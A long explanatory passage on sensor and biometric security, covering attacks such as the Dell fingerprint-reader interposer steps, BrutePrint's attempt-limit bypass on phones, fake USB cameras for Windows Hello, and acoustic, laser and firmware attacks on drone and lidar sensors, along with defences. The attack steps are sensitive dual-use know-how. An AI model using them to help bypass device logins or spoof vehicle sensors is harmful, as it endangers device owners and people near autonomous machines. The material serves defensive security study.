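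On the ThinkPad, SDCP was available but turned off. The reader and the Windows driver instead used a custom version of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TechSpot's *Researchers crack Windows Hello fingerprint authentication* reports that the key depended on the laptop's product name and serial number. Someone holding the laptop can find both, so the encryption did little to stop an attacker with physical access, who was the main threat. Blackwing could then list the IDs of the enrolled fingerprints and enrol a new finger under one of them.

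Neodyme, another security company, describes a related weakness in the Goodix reader of a Lenovo IdeaPad 5. That reader also encrypted its link, using a key shared with the laptop, but software could overwrite the key, so keeping it secret gave limited protection. The researcher installed a new key and streamed images from the reader at about 15 frames a second. The researcher wanted to make the reader work in Linux and didn't bypass the Windows login.

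### The wrong fingerprint database

The Dell is the most instructive of the three because SDCP was on. The Goodix reader works with both Windows and Linux and keeps a separate fingerprint database for each. Linux doesn't support SDCP. The attack combined these facts:

1. Using Linux, the attacker lists the IDs of the enrolled fingerprints.
2. The attacker enrols their own finger in the Linux database, under the ID of a legitimate Windows user.
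3. The attacker disconnects the reader and reconnects it through an external device, which acts as an interposer.
4. When Windows starts, its driver sends the reader a configuration packet that selects the Windows database. The interposer changes the packet so that it selects the Linux database.
5. The attacker touches the reader, which finds a match and reports the user's ID.

NIST's *CVE-2023-50430 Detail* (2023), the official record of the flaw, lists the same two causes: enrolment through Linux didn't follow SDCP, and the reader accepted an unauthenticated configuration packet.

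In the last step, a genuine reader reports a fresh match with a real finger over a protected session. Every check on that report can succeed, because the attacker changed the configuration packet that selects which database the reader searches. ConfuSense exploited the same gap in drones, using a forged command to change a motion sensor's settings. The fingerprint reader could have rejected any configuration packet without a valid tag. It could also have included the database's name in its protected result, much as Liu and colleagues put a GPS receiver's settings under the same signature as its location. Windows would then have detected that the match came from the Linux database and refused it.

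Blackwing thought Microsoft had designed SDCP well but that manufacturers seemed to "misunderstand some of the objectives" (quoted in ACS's *Beware Windows laptop fingerprint scanners can be hacked*). Blackwing advised manufacturers to turn SDCP on and test their implementations thoroughly.

All three laptops Blackwing tested failed, but such a small sample is weak evidence of a widespread problem. If only 37% of laptop models had such a flaw, three models picked at random would all have one about 5% of the time (0.37³). Blackwing's three weren't a random sample either. They covered the leading makes of reader, and Malwarebytes notes that Dell used readers from all three companies. Other laptops with the same readers may therefore have had the same flaws, though their firmware and settings could differ. Jesse D'Aguanno, Blackwing's chief executive, told Dark Reading that all three companies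 had since patched their chips, but neither D'Aguanno nor Dark Reading could confirm it.

### An impostor camera

For face recognition, the camera sends whole frames and Windows does the matching, so an attacker needs a picture of the user rather than just an ID. In 2021, an attacker needed little else, because Windows accepted frames from any compatible USB camera.

*Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2021) describes how researchers at the security company CyberArk built a USB device that impersonated a Windows Hello camera. Cameras for Windows Hello contain a colour sensor and an infrared sensor. The researchers started from an NXP evaluation board and NXP's sample code for a USB camera, added a second sensor to the code, and copied the descriptors of a commercial model. Descriptors are short records of a USB device's maker, type and capabilities, and the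 USB specification provides no way for a computer to check that they are true.

Windows rejected the first version because it didn't answer a request that Windows sends to newer USB devices. The researchers had missed this request because their recording software for Windows didn't capture it. A recording made in Linux showed the exchange, and copying the missing reply solved the problem. Imitation was enough because Windows never requested anything that only a genuine camera could produce.

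The board then sent infrared frames of the target and colour pictures of SpongeBob. Windows signed the attacker in, so the decision evidently depended on the infrared frames alone. A single infrared frame of the target didn't work by itself, but it did when sent with a completely black one. Tsarfati suspected that a liveness check tested for a difference between consecutive frames, but did not confirm this.

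The attacker still has to get an infrared picture. Tsarfati suggests hiding a camera in a lift or using a better camera from across the street. Converting an ordinary colour photograph to infrared might also work, but the researchers hadn't tested that enough to be sure. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its laboratory.

### A list of trusted cameras

Microsoft released a fix in July 2021, less than four months after CyberArk reported the flaw. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) explains that Windows now accepts only trusted cameras for face sign-in. People who had already enrolled had to enter their PIN once after the update. Windows trusts whichever camera new users enrol with.

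This stops an attacker from plugging in an unfamiliar camera. CyberArk assessed in August 2021 that an attacker could still get in by duplicating an external camera that the user already trusted, apparently because Windows recognised trusted cameras by details that another device could copy. A list of trusted devices depends on a reliable way to recognise them, and a USB descriptor is no better for this than the identification register on an accelerometer.

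Users who want stricter protection can change a Windows setting to block all external cameras from face sign-in. Other programs, such as video-calling apps, can still use these cameras.

### Enhanced Sign-in Security

Microsoft's more thorough defense against both kinds of attack is Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS). It was available by 2021, two years before Blackwing's tests, but only on PCs whose manufacturers had installed the necessary hardware and firmware.

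For fingerprints, ESS requires a match-on-chip reader with a Microsoft-issued certificate. For faces, the hypervisor protects the camera's frames from malware by reserving a region of memory that the camera can write to and only the protected matching software can read. Microsoft's description of the face path doesn't include a certificate in the camera. ESS excludes fake cameras plugged into an external USB port, because it doesn't support external cameras. CyberArk's preliminary tests found that ESS reduced the opportunities for attack, but the company still wanted Windows to validate the camera itself.

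The main change since then is that ESS is now on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers for running AI features locally, although some have no compatible built-in sensor. On other PCs, ESS still depends on the manufacturer's choice of hardware or on the user adding a suitable fingerprint reader.

That last option is recent. Microsoft's *July 28, 2026—KB5101684 (OS Builds 26200.8973 and 26100.8973) Preview* (2026) announced the start of support for plug-in fingerprint readers, and Notebookcheck (2026) reports that the regular August security update included it. When a user switches an existing PC to ESS, Windows deletes the old enrolments and the credentials that depend on them, such as passkeys. This is inconvenient but sensible given the Dell attack, because an enrolment made over an unprotected link could be of the attacker's finger.

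ESS can also be off on a computer that supports it. Users can turn it off to sign in with an older external device. If ESS hasn't yet been set on or off, the first sensor the user enrols determines the setting, and ESS stays off if that sensor doesn't support it. Administrators can check the Windows event log, which records whether each sensor is running in the isolated environment.

### Apple's factory pairing

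Apple's Touch ID fingerprint sensor sends its data to the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the one that runs apps. The data travels over an SPI bus and through the main processor, which, according to Apple, can't read it. At the factory, Apple gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a random key that no other pair shares. The sensor and the Enclave use this key to agree on a session key, which encrypts and authenticates the data.

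Like Microsoft, Apple sells a keyboard with a fingerprint sensor. According to Apple, the sensor shares a unique factory key with a security block inside the keyboard, and that block is securely paired with the Secure Enclave in the user's Mac. If the keyboard works as documented, a USB device imitating it would have neither the factory key nor the pairing key.

Apple designs the whole path and can provision both ends together, so its arrangement, unlike SDCP in the laptops, doesn't depend on another company turning a feature on. The drawback is that each sensor is paired with one processor, so even a genuine replacement sensor needs a new pairing.

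All this is the manufacturer's own account. An independent test supports part of it.

### An interposer on ten phones

In *BrutePrint*, Chen and He (2023) tested ten phones from five leading manufacturers. They built an interposer from about $15 of parts and connected it to the SPI bus between the fingerprint sensor and the processor. To install it, an attacker has to remove the phone's back cover and keep the phone for some hours.

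Chen and He could intercept and replace fingerprint images on every phone except the iPhones. The sensors added a checksum to detect electrical noise, but as far as Chen and He knew, only Touch ID encrypted its data. The other phones ran the sensor's driver and the matching software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), as Google has required since Android 6. That kept malware in the main operating system away from the fingerprints, but the TEE still accepted whatever images arrived over the wires.

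An attacker who can submit images electronically can try a large collection of other people's fingerprints until one is similar enough. If the phone wrongly accepts a random fingerprint with probability f and has r enrolled fingers, the chance of success after n images is

1 − (1 − r × f)ⁿ

The table uses f = 1/50,000, which Chen and He give as the highest acceptable rate for a phone.

| Images tried | One enrolled finger | Four enrolled fingers |
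|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 63% | 98% |

Phones normally prevent this by locking after a few failures. But a phone takes several images during each touch and accepts the touch if any of them matches. If the sensor reports an error, the phone cancels the attempt without counting it as a failure. The interposer therefore submits a guess in each image except the last, then corrupts the last image's checksum. If no guess has matched, the phone treats the error as a temporary fault and allows another attempt.

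Images from a public database differ from those taken by a particular phone's sensor, which has its own resolution and fixed pattern of noise. Chen and He trained a neural network to convert the database images to match the sensor's. In a full demonstration on a OnePlus 7 Pro, the converted images always passed the liveness check, and the phone accepted 71% of the spoofs. Chen and He estimated that unlocking the most vulnerable phone would take at least 40 minutes.

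In the test, the iPhones' encrypted link stopped Chen and He from replacing images, as Apple claims, but they still got ten attempts beyond the limit. If a phone never counts an attempt whose message is damaged, an attacker can damage messages on purpose to get more attempts. Ten extra attempts matter little by themselves, as the first row of the table shows, but the Android phones allowed an unlimited number.

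The test shows that a protected link was practical in a mass-market phone years before most other manufacturers used one. It doesn't check Apple's statements about how the company generates and stores the factory keys.

### Mistakes in access control

Other failures happen inside the processor, after the data has left the wires. Noori and Shepherd cite two in commercial chips with TEEs. The identifiers beginning with CVE come from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

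In Qualcomm's TEE, one trusted application could read data from an SPI interface that another had opened, because the TEE didn't make access exclusive (CVE-2016-10423). TrustZone can reserve an SPI controller for the Secure World, but the TEE's operating system has to separate the programs inside the Secure World from each other. If a phone's fingerprint sensor used such an interface, a bug in an unrelated trusted application could let an attacker read the fingerprint data. Noori and Shepherd describe the flaw as exposing data, not as letting an attacker change it.

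The second flaw affected NXP's i.MX processors. Insecure controller settings let Normal World software bypass TrustZone's memory protection (CVE-2021-36133). This flaw is worse for attested inputs because the Secure World's memory can hold both the checked readings and the keys.

Remote attestation can miss such a mistake because official firmware with insecure settings still has an approved hash. The device fails attestation only after someone discovers the flaw and the verifier removes that firmware version from the approved list. Signing the hardware description, as Fortress does, doesn't fix the settings either if the manufacturer chose the wrong ones.

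A buyer cannot learn from either entry how many devices were exposed or whether anyone attacked them. Both flaws still support Noori and Shepherd's case for SensorGuard-RV, but outsiders have scrutinized that design far less than either product.

Sensor drivers have shipped with flaws too. In SensorAPI, Bosch's driver code for its sensors, a malformed reply from a spoofed or compromised sensor could expose or corrupt measurements and other data in the processor's memory (CVE-2026-42806). The TPM Genie study had found the same kind of error in drivers for security chips.

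SMASheD, an attack on Android, worked above the bus and the driver and needed no fault in either. It used a helper service, launched through Android's debugging interface, that let malicious apps read sensor events and inject false ones for other apps to receive. A fall-detection app would have processed false accelerometer readings as though they came from the phone.

### Signing keys in camera firmware

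The signing key is the most valuable target in a camera that signs photographs. The security firm ElcomSoft extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. Jang writes that this compromised both companies' image authentication systems. An attacker with such a key can sign any picture on a computer, without an interposer or even a camera, and the verification software will accept it.

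The damage depends on how many cameras share the key. If each camera has its own, the manufacturer can revoke one key without affecting the others, but revoking a key shared by a whole model also removes the proof from every genuine photograph those cameras have taken.

A leaked signing key also casts doubt on photographs taken before the leak. A forger can put an old date on a new fake before signing it, so the signature no longer distinguishes the fake from a real photograph of that date. New firmware with a better-protected key helps only with later pictures. An old photograph can keep its value as evidence if someone recorded its hash with an independent timestamping service before the key leaked, because the forger can't get a timestamp that early for a new fake. A login system recovers more easily, since a patched fingerprint reader is safe from the old attack the next time someone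 uses it.

Jang proposes generating and using the key only inside a TEE. That would make extraction harder, though a TEE with access-control flaws like those above might still expose the key. Keeping it inside the image sensor, as Apple says it does, isolates it further.

Protecting the key doesn't ensure that the camera signs the right data, a problem Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out". This is because a signing app can't distinguish an injected picture from a real one.

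A verifier could judge such a picture better if the signed record described how the device captured it. Jang proposes that the record include whether the sensor passed authentication, which encryption protected its link, and the frame's number in the session. The time and location would come directly from trusted hardware, not from the main operating system. A newspaper could then accept a picture from an authenticated sensor and ask more questions about one from an unprotected link. This remains a proposal, and even a complete record would look normal if the photographer had pointed the camera at a screen.

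## When the sensor itself is deceived or compromised

An authentication tag covers the data that leaves the sensor, but not the physical scene that produced it. Suppose someone places a monitor in front of an authenticated camera and plays a video of an empty road. The camera tags its picture of the monitor, the processor accepts the tag, and the attested program runs the right model. Every check succeeds, but the model finds no pedestrian because its input shows the video rather than the actual road.

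An attacker can also disturb the transducer, the part of the sensor that responds to the physical world, or gain control of the sensor's firmware or key. A compromised sensor can attack the processor that reads it. Most of the defences compare the reading with something the attacker is assumed not to control, so they are less reliable if the attacker can influence that too.

### Staged scenes and moved sensors

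An attacker can also produce misleading readings by moving the sensor instead of staging the scene. A courier could leave a temperature sensor that signs its readings in a fridge while the vaccines it should be monitoring warm up in a van. A tamper-evident seal joining the sensor to the vaccines would help if someone inspects it on arrival.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of the field (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge"), describes subtler ways to change a scene. Some researchers print patches that mislead a vision model, optimising the pattern over many distances and viewing angles so that it still works as a car approaches. Others have proposed a physical object that a vehicle misdetects with both its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In these attacks the sensors record the scene correctly, but the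 model's output is wrong.

One defence against staging is an active challenge, in which the device changes the scene unpredictably and checks for the effect. A phone could light the user's face with six flashes, each in one of four colours picked at random. A video recorded beforehand would show the right reflections only one time in 4,096. But an attacker who can generate the picture live could add each colour as it appears. The challenge also works only within range of the phone's light, so it wouldn't work for a street.

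Some chips can test their own transducer. Software could run the self-test on the ADXL343 accelerometer at random moments and check that the output changes by the expected amount. Passing would show that the sensing mass can still move, but it would not show what causes the movement measured at other times.

### Sound that moves the sensing mass

Signal injection uses sound, light or electromagnetic energy to make a sensor or its wiring report false values. Motion sensors are vulnerable to sound because their tiny masses have a resonant frequency, at which a weak vibration produces a large movement. The converter digitises this movement along with any real motion before the sensor computes an authentication tag.

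A sound too high for people to hear can still register as slow movement, because the chip measures the mass only at intervals. Suppose it takes 1,000 samples a second and the mass vibrates at 27,020 Hz. Between samples, the mass completes 27 full cycles and a fiftieth of another. The samples therefore trace a wave that repeats every 50 samples, or 20 times a second, which a flight controller can't easily tell from a real wobble.

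Mohan, Yang and colleagues, in *IMUFUZZER*, built a program that searches for attacks of this kind on drones. In a simulator, it adds a sine wave to the output of an accelerometer or gyroscope:

false reading = true reading + A sin(2πFt)

The program varies the flight path, the frequency F and the strength A, and continues from the combinations that cause the largest control errors. In 24-hour runs, it found an average of 113 failed missions, compared with 35 for a random search. The researchers grouped the failures into 23 distinct attacks on the ArduPilot autopilot.

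The effect of an attack depended heavily on what the drone was doing. In physical tests, the researchers aimed a 27.4 kHz tone at a drone's gyroscope on three missions. The drone completed a hover and a straight flight with minor instability, but crashed on a route with more varied manoeuvres. A safety test limited to hovering would have missed the danger. In the simulations, six of the 23 attacks needed no particular manoeuvre, while others worked only during a turn or a descent.

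The simulated attacks are weaker evidence than the crash. The search limited each disturbance to the strength that real sensors had shown under sound, but it allowed frequencies up to about 50 kHz. None of the 23 published frequencies is within 3 kHz of the resonance that Mohan and colleagues list for the sensor in question. The simulations show how ArduPilot reacts to a vibrating signal, but not whether sound at those frequencies would produce one. An attacker would first have to find the target sensor's resonance, which took the researchers an extensive sweep.

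### Steering a drone through its gyroscope

In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim showed that small gyroscope errors can send a drone somewhere, which takes more control than crashing it, even when GPS is working normally. They exploited a timing difference in the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots. In both, gyroscope readings reach the motor controls almost at once, but the software that estimates sensor errors has to wait for evidence that arrives more slowly.

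Suppose a drone is hovering and an attacker adds a false rotation of 0.06 radians per second (about 3.4 degrees per second) to its gyroscope:

1. The controller sees an unwanted rotation and commands the opposite one.
2. The gyroscope now reads zero, although the drone is really turning at 0.06 radians per second.
3. After one second the drone has tilted by about 0.06 radians. Its thrust then pushes it sideways at 9.8 × sin(0.06), or about 0.6 metres per second squared.
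4. The drone drifts until GPS positions reveal that something is wrong. No other sensor measures rotation directly, so the software has to infer the gyroscope's error from the drift.

In 50 simulated flights, the software took an average of 2.5 seconds to start correcting the gyroscope, and the drone strayed by about 400 metres. The software started correcting an accelerometer error with the same initial effect after 0.14 seconds, and the drone moved by only 2.2 metres, because the software can compare the accelerometer directly with GPS velocity.

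A constant error stops working once the software has learned to subtract it. Han and Kim therefore used reinforcement learning to train a program that monitors the drone's movement and picks a new error every second. In 1,200 simulated attacks, the program steered the drone from 220 metres away into a circle with a 10-metre radius 85.1% of the time. A simpler rule that recalculated the direction every second succeeded in 5 of 24 attempts (20.8%). The errors stayed within 0.06 radians per second, below the 0.15 at which PX4 declares the gyroscope faulty.

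The program also succeeded in all seven flights with real drones, from about 52 metres away and in gusts of up to 7.9 metres per second. However, Han and Kim sent the errors to the drone in radio messages, not as sound or light. The program relied on data from the drone's own sensors, because they had no equipment for tracking it from outside. The flights are good evidence that the autopilot is vulnerable to false gyroscope readings, but they don't demonstrate a complete attack from a distance.

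Other work makes the missing step plausible. Han and Kim cite an experiment in which researchers attached a small acoustic device to a drone and sustained a gyroscope error of 5 degrees per second in flight, more than Han and Kim's attack needs. Nobody has yet combined such a device with outside tracking and the steering program.

### Lasers and radio waves

Light can affect sensors that aren't designed to detect it. If an attacker varies a laser's brightness in the pattern of a sound wave and aims it at a small microphone, the microphone outputs a signal as though it had picked up that sound. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives 25 metres as the longest range for this attack. An opaque cover that lets sound through would block much of the light.

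A lidar is harder to protect because it has to admit light at the wavelength the attacker uses. It measures distance by timing how long each laser pulse takes to return, so a false pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like an object 30 metres away.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) sent false pulses to a robot's lidar to mislead the software that works out the robot's position from its surroundings. The equipment tracked the lidar using a camera and a motorised turntable. In real-world trials, the attack caused severe position errors nearly every time in all three programs tested, including one that combines lidar with a motion sensor.

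A lidar can make its pulses hard to imitate, for example by varying their timing and ignoring echoes that don't match. This is an active challenge like the coloured flashes, but an attacker can overwhelm it with a large number of pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attack that fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, so that almost every measurement picks up several false echoes. The resulting points are close to random noise, and vehicles can still miss pedestrians even with existing countermeasures. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full light signal instead of the finished points, which requires the sensor to provide much more data than usual.

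Whether a tag helps against radio interference depends on where the interference enters. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that interference put coloured strips across pictures, which made object detectors less accurate. If the interference changes the pixel values before the sensor computes its tag, the damaged picture still carries a valid tag, but if it enters through the cable afterwards, as in many camera experiments, the picture fails verification.

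The light-shielded pixels mentioned earlier could help in the first situation, because they should stay dark whatever the scene. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* models the attacker's chance of going unnoticed as pʳ, where p is the chance that a change to one row of pixels goes unnoticed and r is the number of rows the attack changes. With p = 0.9 and 20 rows, the attack goes unnoticed about 12% of the time. The formula assumes the rows are independent, which is only approximately true.

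At its best equal error rate, the detector missed 2.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean samples. If it checked each frame separately at 30 frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. A car would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting, which would give a short attack time to work.

### Valid tags from a compromised sensor

An attacker inside the sensor doesn't need to overpower the real signal. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put malware into a lidar in a closed test environment, with technical help from the vendor. They didn't break into a real supply chain, so the experiment shows what such malware could do but not how easily someone could install it.

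The malware stayed inactive until it received a light signal. Lidars commonly record the two strongest echoes of each pulse, because one pulse can hit the edge of a near object and then a farther one. The researchers built a handheld light source that encoded a short key in these echoes. The key activated the malware from up to 91 metres away outdoors, and also when the lidar moved past at 56 kilometres an hour. Because the light carried only the key, the attacker didn't have to aim precisely or keep illuminating the sensor.

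Once active, the malware added points to the lidar's output or removed them. False obstacles made an autonomous vehicle running unmodified production software abandon its mission. When the malware removed a real obstacle's points, the vehicle hit the obstacle. The vehicle's cameras were working normally, but its software seems to have relied mainly on the lidar to locate obstacles.

Tags on the lidar's output wouldn't have prevented the collision, because the malware changed the points before they left the sensor. The best defence is to hash the firmware and reject the sensor if the hash is wrong. SPDM can carry the hash, but the hash has to come from a part of the sensor that the attacker doesn't control, such as permanent start-up code that hashes the firmware before running it.

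Hallyburton and Pajic identify three gaps in this defence:

- Many vehicles check the main computer's software at start-up but not the software in their sensors.
- A dishonest supplier can add malware before the manufacturer signs the firmware. The malicious version's hash is then the approved one.
- Calibration tables and settings also affect the output, and the signature on the firmware often doesn't cover them.

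A check at start-up also misses malware that gets in later through a bug. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that sensors attest their code while they run, which isn't yet standard practice. Repeated checks could catch a later change, but not malware that was in the approved version from the beginning. Someone other than the supplier has to examine the code to find that malware.

An attacker who copies a sensor's key can sign false data without altering the sensor, as the extraction of keys from camera firmware showed. The defence is revocation, in which the manufacturer publishes a list of compromised keys and verifiers reject anything signed with them. This works only after someone discovers the theft, and only on devices that have received the list. A car that downloads the list once a week could accept a stolen key for up to seven days after the key is listed.

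Revoking a key can also disable a sensor that the device needs. If the key belongs to a car's only forward camera, revoking it turns off automatic braking until a garage replaces the camera or its key. This is an inconvenience when it affects one car, but if every car of that model shares the key, a thief could publish it and force the manufacturer to either disable all of their cameras or trust a key that anyone can use.

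### A sensor that attacks its host

Driver code often relies on the sensor behaving as its data sheet specifies. The Bosch flaw mentioned earlier shows what can happen when it doesn't. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42806* (2026) describes a driver for the BME690, a gas sensor that heats its sensing element in up to ten steps. The driver stores three ten-byte tables in a 30-byte buffer (bytes 0 to 29), and the last table holds the waiting time for each step.

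The sensor's reply contains a four-bit step number, from 0 to 15. The driver looks up byte 20 + step without checking that the step is at most 9. Step 9 gives byte 29, the last in the buffer, but step 15 gives byte 35, which belongs to something else in memory. The driver then copies that byte into the waiting-time field.

An attacker can't use this flaw to overwrite the program's memory, and its severity score is a moderate 4.3 out of 10. Two flaws published the same day are more dangerous. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42804* (2026) describes one in the driver for Bosch's BHI360 motion sensor, which reads a message length of up to 255 from the sensor and copies that many bytes into a 17-byte buffer. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address where the program continues after the function ends. A counterfeit sensor or an interposer could use this to run its own code on the processor.

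OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42805* (2026) describes almost the same mistake in the driver for the BHI385. It scores 8.4, against 7.6 for the BHI360, mainly because Bosch rated the BHI385 attack as local and the BHI360 attack as requiring physical access. The higher score doesn't mean the BHI385 bug does more damage. According to CERT@VDE, a German security coordination centre, Bosch's advisory of 31 August 2026 covers several flaws of this kind in four software packages. The public records listed no known attacks.

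The problem affects more than one company. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64504* describes a Linux accelerometer driver that used the sensor's count of waiting samples without checking it, so a false count could make the driver write outside its buffer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0849* (2026) describes a similar overflow in the Zephyr operating system's driver for a cryptographic chip.

In VECODI, where the driver is part of the attested program, a bug like the one in the BHI360 driver could let a malicious sensor control the label that the Secure World signs without producing a convincing picture.

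The defence is strict parsing, in which the driver checks every length, count and index from the sensor before using it. Checking a tag first rejects data from an interposer without the key, but not from a compromised sensor that has it. If a count is too large, the fix for the Linux driver clamps it to the largest allowed value. Clamping protects memory, but if the BME690 driver clamped step 15 to step 9, it would report a plausible waiting time for the wrong step. For an attested input, it is safer to discard the whole reading and record a fault.

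Strict parsing can't detect a false value in a valid format. A temperature reading of 18 degrees passes even if the room is on fire. The processor needs a second source of information to catch false readings.

### Three sensors and one liar

Suppose three thermometers measure the same room. Two work correctly and read 20.1 and 20.4 °C, but an attacker controls the third. The processor can combine the readings by taking their mean or their median (the middle value).

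| Situation | Readings (°C) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 20.1, 20.2, 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| One false reading, very high | 20.1, 20.4, 90.0 | 43.5 | 20.4 |
| One false reading, very low | −40.0, 20.1, 20.4 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Two colluding sensors | 20.1, 35.0, 35.2 | 30.1 | 35.0 |

With three sensors, one false reading can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, but it can't move the median outside the range of the two honest readings. If the false reading is above both, the median is the higher honest reading. If it is below both, the median is the lower one. If it falls between them, it becomes the median but is still within the honest range.

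In the last row, two of the three sensors collude. Both of their false readings are above the honest one, so the median is also false. In general, the median withstands f false readings if there are at least 2f + 1 sensors.

Drones that use majority voting have the same weakness. *VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who deceives two of a drone's three gyroscopes can make the autopilot discard the unaffected one.

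The guarantee also requires the honest readings to be close together and to describe the same thing. Two thermometers at opposite ends of a warehouse might differ by five degrees, and a compromised third could then report anything in between. Cameras and lidars don't produce directly comparable numbers, so software must first convert their data to a common form, such as a list of obstacles.

If a vehicle has only two such sensors and they disagree, it can't tell which one is wrong. Stopping is usually the safest response, but it lets anyone who can deceive one sensor stop the vehicle.

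### Why sensors fail together

Redundancy works best when sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given moment, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. But if a single cause makes all three fail at once, the chance is still 1%, and the extra sensors have gained nothing.

Sensors of the same model are likely to share such a cause. Mohan and colleagues list the frequencies at which sound disturbs several motion sensors:

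| Model | Accelerometer | Gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| ADXL345 | 3.8 kHz | – |
| L3G4200D | – | 8.1 kHz |
| MPU-6050 | 5.3 kHz | 26.86 kHz |
| MPU-9250 | 20.6 kHz | 27.3 kHz |

One tone could disturb three MPU-6050 gyroscopes at once. Replacing one of them with an L3G4200D wouldn't protect the median of their readings, because the tone would still affect the other two. All three need clearly different resonances, so that an attacker has to play at least two tones to corrupt the median. The MPU-6050 and MPU-9250 are a poor pair, because their gyroscopes resonate less than half a kilohertz apart.

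Sensors of the same make can share firmware. A malicious supplier can put the same code into an entire production run, and three identical lidars would then respond to the same trigger.

Buying sensors from different manufacturers doesn't help if one stimulus reaches them all. In the radio experiments on drones, the circuit board acted as the antenna, so the choice of motion sensor made little difference. The object that misleads both camera and lidar is another example. Sensors can also depend on each other in easily overlooked ways. The *SoK* on autonomous vehicles describes an attack in which false GPS signals upset a lidar's calibration. A vehicle that used the lidar to check its GPS would then be comparing two results of the same false signal.

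### Checking readings against physics

A drone can't start spinning without a cause, and its autopilot knows what it has told the motors to do. Wang and colleagues' system, VIMU, uses this as a reference that doesn't come from a sensor. It predicts the drone's next state from the current one:

x(t + 1) = F(x(t), u(t))

where x includes position, speed and tilt, u is the set of motor commands, and F is a model of the drone's mass, thrust and air resistance. VIMU then subtracts each prediction from the sensor's reading. Noise makes these differences fluctuate around zero, while an attack tends to push them in one direction. VIMU both adds up the differences and averages them over time, which filters out rapid noise.

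If all the gyroscope readings seem false, VIMU ignores them and flies the drone using its predictions. It holds new motion readings in a buffer for half a second before they can influence the predicted state, so it has time to detect an attack first.

The researchers tested this on a real drone by adding 0.60 radians per second to all three gyroscopes. The drone crashed at once with recovery switched off, but with recovery on it held its attitude for about 26 seconds, long enough to descend 26 metres at one metre a second. In real flights, VIMU raised the alarm after about 20 milliseconds, while a version that only added up the differences didn't react within a second. The extra computation raised the processor's average load during a hover from 51% to 70%.

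VIMU's predictions are reliable only if it starts with an accurate position, speed and tilt, and the motors do what the autopilot tells them. It isn't designed to handle collisions or flight close to obstacles. Errors in the model also accumulate once there are no good readings to correct them, so the drone has to land soon.

A patient attacker can exploit the detector's tolerance for noise. If a simple detector averages the differences and raises an alarm above 0.03 radians per second, a steady error of 0.02 radians per second will never trigger it. Without correction, that error adds up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, after ten seconds. A lower threshold limits the attacker to smaller errors but causes more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested attackers who knew the detector's settings and stayed just below its threshold, and VIMU limited them more than earlier systems did.

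Han and Kim tested their steering attack against one of those earlier systems, a 2018 detector that also compares readings with motor commands. It detected only 5 of 21 successful attacks, all from particular directions. VIMU might do better, because in simulation it caught most constant gyroscope errors of 0.04 and 0.06 radians per second, and the steering attack often holds its error at 0.06 for several seconds. But the attack also changes its error every second, and nobody has published a test of VIMU against it.

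Cameras are harder to check this way because no equation predicts which objects will come into view. Software can reject a pedestrian who appears in the middle of an empty road and vanishes a frame later, or a parked car that jumps three metres sideways. It can't reject a video of an empty road on those grounds if the motion in the video matches the car's.
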